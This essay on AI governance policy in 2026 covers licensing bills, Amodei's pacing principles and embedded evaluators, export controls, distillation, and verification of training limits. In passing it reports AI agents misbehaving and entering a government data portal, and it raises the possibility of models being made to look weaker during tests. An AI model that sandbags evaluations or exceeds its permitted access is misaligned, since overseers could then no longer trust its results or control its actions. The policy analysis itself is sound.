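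Executive Order 14409 likewise makes government testing before release voluntary. In practice this may differ little from a licence, because Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States has a form of pre-deployment approval that Congress has not voted for.

An informal system like this makes favouritism easier. If officials delay a company's model, the company has no legal deadline to cite and no clear right to appeal. It may also hesitate to criticise an administration that can delay its products, especially after Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism.

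The FRONTIER Act would limit this danger by requiring written reasons for each emergency order and making the Secretary justify it at a hearing. One weakness is that the Secretary would appoint the official who runs the system, and the July text does not require Senate confirmation.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Companies and democratic governments would then work together to govern the pace of AI. Finally, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI later made the same promise.

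An embedded evaluator can learn things that testers of a finished model can't, such as how the company trained it, what staff use it for, and whether they follow the company's safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in late November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Confidentiality agreements, which the companies' own employees sign, could partly solve that problem.

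Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies choose their own inspectors or set their own pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, since they may not be independent if Anthropic's funders do. He adds that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble that of Arthur Andersen with Enron, whose misleading accounts the accounting firm approved.

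*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, makes a similar complaint, arguing that people with ties to Anthropic would end up controlling its competitors.

Karpf is right that voluntary inspection is weak, because a company can end it when it becomes inconvenient. But while there is no law, some inspection is better than none, and it lets legislators see what works before they make it compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would choose and pay the organisations that verify them, which creates a conflict of interest. The Act tries to limit this conflict by requiring verification organisations to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and the Government Accountability Office would report on it every year.

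### The five principles

Amodei's November essay moves some way towards Karpf's position, since it asks Congress to make the rules binding. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Hot Air summarise his five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
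3. Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with no human involvement.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, which is what Amodei means by pacing the frontier.

The first two principles cover all three of a company's decisions, so as written they go further than a law that covers only releases. But his company's record in Congress is less impressive than Amodei's principles. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety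 advocates protested, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's essay, which appeared six weeks after the leak, contains principles rather than legal text, so Congress should wait for the wording before treating the essay as a change of position.

The fifth principle would also spare companies the competition-law risk of agreeing with each other to slow down, because they would only be obeying the same law. A bipartisan bill from July would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill deals with threats such as distillation and would not clearly allow companies to agree on a slower pace.

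### How a speed limit would work

The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between the end of a model's training and its use in building the next one. Researchers would use the time to test the model and improve security. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A public agency could extend the legal waiting period.

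A simple model shows what the wait would do. Suppose that building the next model takes W days with the help of older models, and that the newest model makes the work s times faster. With a waiting period of w days, shorter than W, the work takes:

w + (W − w) / s

The table uses an invented W of 180 days.

| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times faster |
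|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait makes the next model take 50% longer if AI doubles the speed of research, but more than five times as long if AI makes research ten times faster. The limit therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help, but a large effect if progress starts to accelerate out of control. This is probably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

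The effect would weaken over time, because W would shrink as each model completed its wait and joined the older ones. Once the older models could build a successor by themselves in less than 90 days, the wait would no longer slow the work. Amodei's fifth principle or the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would then have to slow it instead.

Companies could also get around the rule by labeling ordinary research as safety research, or by improving a model in steps too small to count as a new frontier model. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this by checking which models staff had used and for what.

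Critics disagree about whether the limit is too strict or too weak. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei that he had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would hold its kill switch. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only the biggest laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep out competitors. Casar replied that slowing development is not enough and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Le Pogam's first point is a good reason for hearings and court review. Casar's depends on whether people could learn to control such systems in the time gained by slowing development, which nobody knows.

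Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a useful example, but it can't replace a legal limit because the company can end it at any time.

### Writing rules before they are needed

A legislature can save time by agreeing in advance on a rule that takes effect automatically when a test shows that a model has reached a certain capability. Legislators can debate for a year what should happen if AI becomes able to run a research laboratory by itself, and the country loses no time if they finish before a model can do it. The proposal by Fist and colleagues to slow companies down only when automated research becomes dangerous would work this way.

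Someone has to measure how well AI systems develop their successors. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require CAISI to track this, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development.

Measurements of this kind are still rough. METR's estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. If task length doubles every four months, a rule triggered by those estimates could start almost five months too early or too late. That is much less than the 39 months the EU took to pass the AI Act. Congress could also set the trigger well below the level it fears and accept that the rule would often start early.

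Companies would have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and American regulators did not expose this until 2015. An evaluator inside the company would be more likely to notice such a trick than one who received only the finished model.

Congress can also set goals and leave the details to an agency, which can update them faster. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, after public comment, and require them to review the rules for safety plans every year. Verification organisations would lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete. Voters have less control over an agency than over Congress, but the comment period would let people object to a standard before it applied. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would need to state clearly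 which decisions it was leaving to the agency, or courts might make them instead.

Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a rule. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden some state AI laws for only three years unless Congress renewed the provision (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An expiry date is more dangerous on a safeguard, because a deadlocked Congress can let the safeguard lapse without voting against it. The federal ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after it began.

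Expiry dates suit emergency powers better. The Secretary's first order under the FRONTIER Act would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary found that the danger remained. Congress would receive every order but could cancel one only by passing a new law, which the president could veto. The Supreme Court set that requirement for overturning executive decisions in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution.

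Congress could strengthen its control by requiring a new law to extend an emergency order beyond, say, six months. A company would then know that officials could not stop its model indefinitely on their own. But if the model really was dangerous, Congress would have to agree on what to do about it within six months.

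## Can democracies gain time by restricting rivals or by agreeing with them?

A law that slows American companies gives the public more time only if China doesn't use that time to pull ahead. To guard against this, the United States can either slow China too, mainly by withholding chips, or agree with Beijing on limits for both countries. It has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, but its talks with Beijing about AI have produced little more than a promise to continue them.

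### How export controls work

The American rules set a performance limit for chips. A company that wants to sell China a chip above the limit needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. A restricted chip made abroad, for example in Taiwan, also needs a licence if the factory uses American machines or software to make it, as nearly every advanced factory does.

Companies can design products that fall just under a fixed limit. The 2022 rules covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China a version called the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover such chips in October 2023.

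Controls on chip-making tools act more slowly, but they limit what China can make for itself. Factories print circuits on silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. According to Anthropic, they have also failed to mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

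### Where the controls leak

Smugglers usually buy chips legally in one country and send them on to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers this way. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing all the smuggled chips would set China back only about two months.

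Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips without importing them. American law long covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The rule's effectiveness will therefore depend largely on how well American cloud companies check who their customers are.

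Licensed sales could matter as much as smuggling. The Trump administration was to get 25% of the revenue in exchange for letting Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips and each were as powerful as an H100, the American lead would have shrunk by about 1.7 months, nearly as much as from years of smuggling.

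Enforcement has been weak too. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only on 23 November, after the company had become part of a national scandal.

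### The chip rules in the defence bill

The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that a scandal at Nvidia has given Congress a mandate to make export controls harder to reverse.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop a bill that would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers.

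| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, and limit remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Start negotiations with allies over chip-making tools, then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers |

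Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the Overwatch Act with a permanent ban, while Eastland's later report describes one lasting at least 18 months. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

These measures were not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump to sign this one because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress often takes years to act on AI, but it may pass these measures within weeks, largely because the bills were ready when the scandal broke.

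For now, the H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling the chip there. Both parties say the agency that enforces the controls has too few experts, and passing a law won't create more inspectors.

### Can companies stop distillation?

Chinese companies can partly make up for the chip shortage by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, run software that looks for signs of mass copying, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

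These are the companies' own figures, and even a 99% cut may leave many exchanges. ChinaTalk reports that an Alibaba campaign involved 151 million. One per cent of that is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to greatly improve a small model. A model learns less from an exchange without the reasoning, but Chinese developers can train another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

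Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a customer uses Claude to write software, many of the steps run on the customer's computer, so a copier can record which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and check whether the code works. Resellers in China also sell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Stricter identity checks would help but would also burden honest customers.

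Theft could matter more than distillation, because a stolen model can be used without retraining. Parrack, citing RAND, warns that American labs are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state. He thinks a slower pace would give them time to improve their security, so a slowdown would use up some of their lead but could also protect some of it from theft.

### How much time could controls gain?

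If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation saves China about 6.5 months, stopping both distillation and smuggling would add roughly eight months to the American lead. A lead of six to nine months would become 14 to 17 months, within the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hopes for. If distillation matters as little as some researchers think, the gain would be about two months. Neither distillation nor smuggling will stop completely, and chips already in China will keep working for years.

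Even the higher figure is much shorter than the time the EU took to pass the AI Act. Controls could allow time for a waiting period or emergency rules, but they can't give a legislature several years to deliberate unless American companies also have other lasting advantages.

### Objections to controls

Selling China better chips would probably help its labs now without making it give up on Huawei. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its chips. Chinese chips did gain a large share of that market after the controls began, which supports his argument. But Beijing started funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls, and it didn't stop when Washington allowed sales of the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for that chip as China built its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,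 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Controls on chip-making tools address Huang's objection more directly than controls on chips do, because a company gains less from a protected market if it can make only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. A breakthrough in Chinese chip-making tools would change this, and tighter controls give China more reason to fund one.

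Lost sales are a weaker argument against restricting Nvidia than against restricting toolmakers. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. ASML, a toolmaker, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Some of that money pays for the research that keeps Western companies ahead, so a government that forbids the sales may have to replace part of the funding.

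Critics also cite smuggling as proof that controls don't work. Supporters reply that controls can slow a rival even if some chips are smuggled, and Chinese executives seem to agree. According to Anthropic, which has its own interest in tighter controls, one executive told an interviewer that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

### Which democracies would have to cooperate?

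No single country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. Five places supply most of what China can't yet replace:

| Place | What it supplies | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software and some factory tools | Nvidia and the toolmakers want Chinese customers |
| Netherlands | ASML's printing machines | China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's tools and specialised chemicals | China can restrict the rare earths that Japanese industry needs, as it did in 2010 |
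| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most of the best processors | Nearby China claims the island and threatens to take it |
| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories in China |

Each supplier country has a reason to keep selling while the others give up sales. During the Cold War, Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could block an exception. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly broke its rules by selling equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it is little use for coordinating controls against rivals. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands instead reached their own understanding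 on chip-making tools in January 2023.

Allies may agree about the danger and still object to the United States deciding for them. The MATCH Act would begin with negotiation but let the United States impose its rules if an ally refused. That would make the controls harder to escape, but American legislators, whom Dutch and Japanese voters can't remove, could then decide what Dutch and Japanese companies may sell. China can also punish an ally with less harm to itself than if it punished the United States. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company, in 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European carmakers soon ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

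The group doesn't match any list of democracies, either. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections but fall under the November rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved advanced chips for state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both autocracies. Washington seems to choose partners more by what they supply and whether it trusts them with chips than by whether they are democracies.

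### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations before their September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

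The two governments' published texts differ slightly, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November". The White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

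The leaders described the purpose differently too. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi spoke at the White House of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement commits either country to a slower pace.

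A hotline would still be useful. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them, and these agents got into an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington would need to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. But neither government has published a definition of an "incident", as an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also haven't said who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

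A better precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI could list the incidents that require a call, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent entering another country's infrastructure.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreement.

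Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader, since an automatic gun that shoots down missiles might break it but not the second. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither promise. It reports only that Xi called for better coordination on AI safety and for human control. Bessent's account is evidence that the leaders discussed military AI, but there is no public text that anyone could use to hold Beijing to either promise.

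Some Chinese and American experts want to start with modest steps. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries would benefit from containing an AI-enabled attack before it spread through shared software. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for the two governments to build "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Talking could prevent an unwanted war, but it wouldn't give legislatures more time.

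### How could anyone verify a limit on training?

An agreement that did gain time would have to slow both countries, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Suppose they agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. The number of chips needed to break that limit is:

chips = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of speed used × seconds)

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. Breaking the limit in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 450 megawatts, as much as 370,000 American homes. Breaking it over a year would take only about 80,000 chips and 110 megawatts.

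Verification could combine several checks:

1. **Declare the chips.** Each country lists its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors compare the lists with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips.
2. **Look for hidden sites.** Satellites can spot construction and cooling equipment, and electricity records can show unusual demand.
3. **Inspect declared sites.** Inspectors check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips. If a fraction f of the chips don't match the records, n checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1% wrong, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem.
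4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Training makes thousands of chips exchange data for weeks, while serving customers usually needs much smaller groups of chips. Power meters and network sensors could show the difference without copying the model.
5. **Check the training record.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match.

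The two governments have never tried this system on each other, and every step has gaps. Epoch's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough chips for four illegal 90-day runs at once, so the first count would have to be far more accurate than any outsiders can make today.

Workload checks are also getting harder. In much of today's post-training, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, or use better methods to build a forbidden capability with fewer operations than the limit allows. No one knows whether the saved fingerprints would survive tampering by a government that had physical control of the chips for years.

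Tracking chips' locations might be a start. Industry groups that include Nvidia had called it untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. But finding a chip is much easier than proving what it computed. China also has reasons to distrust American tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20 chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied.

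### A treaty that lasted and one that failed

The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each, under its counting rules. It was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and both countries met its limits on time. To check compliance, they exchanged data on their forces and missile tests, watched each other with satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections. Americans also monitored the gates of a Russian missile factory. They argued about details, but neither country could have hidden a large new missile force for long.

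The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials hid much of their weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

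Each side suspected the other. The United States had publicly given up biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were lying. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. A free press and an open legislature had not convinced him, so a democracy that wants a rival to trust its restraint on AI may also have to let inspectors in.

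A large AI training run needs a huge building and a lot of power, which makes it easier to find than a germ laboratory. But the same building can also serve ordinary customers, just as a vaccine plant can grow weapons. An AI treaty would therefore need inspections like START's and some way to check what the chips were doing. START didn't need that second check because a missile has only one purpose. Good inspections also wouldn't guarantee that the treaty lasted. Russia suspended its part in START's successor in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

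### Do controls help or prevent an agreement?

Anthropic argues that the United States will have the best chance of cooperating with China on safety if the American lead is large. On this view, Beijing would bargain in exchange for something it wanted, such as access to chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to talk, although Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

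Chinese officials describe the controls as the obstacle. In July, when American legislators moved to add the chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, wants Washington to take "concrete steps" to undo the damage (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). In the same state-run newspaper, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful and called on officials to carry out the leaders' existing understandings.

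So far, controls haven't ended the talks. China agreed to the AI dialogue while they were in force, and Xi met Trump three days after the new rule came out. But Beijing gives up very little by talking. Accepting a limit on training would be a much bigger concession because it could keep China in second place, and Chinese leaders would probably demand chips or an end to some controls in return.

Rivals could also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded a month later with broad controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act is probably "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. The current truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

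Writing the controls into law makes them more reliable, because a president can no longer trade them for a favour. But it also makes them harder to trade for something valuable, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. Congress could keep that option by letting the president ease a named restriction only if China accepted verified limits and Congress approved the exchange.

Controls also make an agreement harder to verify. Smugglers hide chips that inspectors would need to count, and a Chinese factory is less likely than TSMC to share its sales records with Washington. If the United States sells China advanced chips as part of a deal, it could insist on tracking them from the start, but that offer is worth less as China makes more of its own chips.
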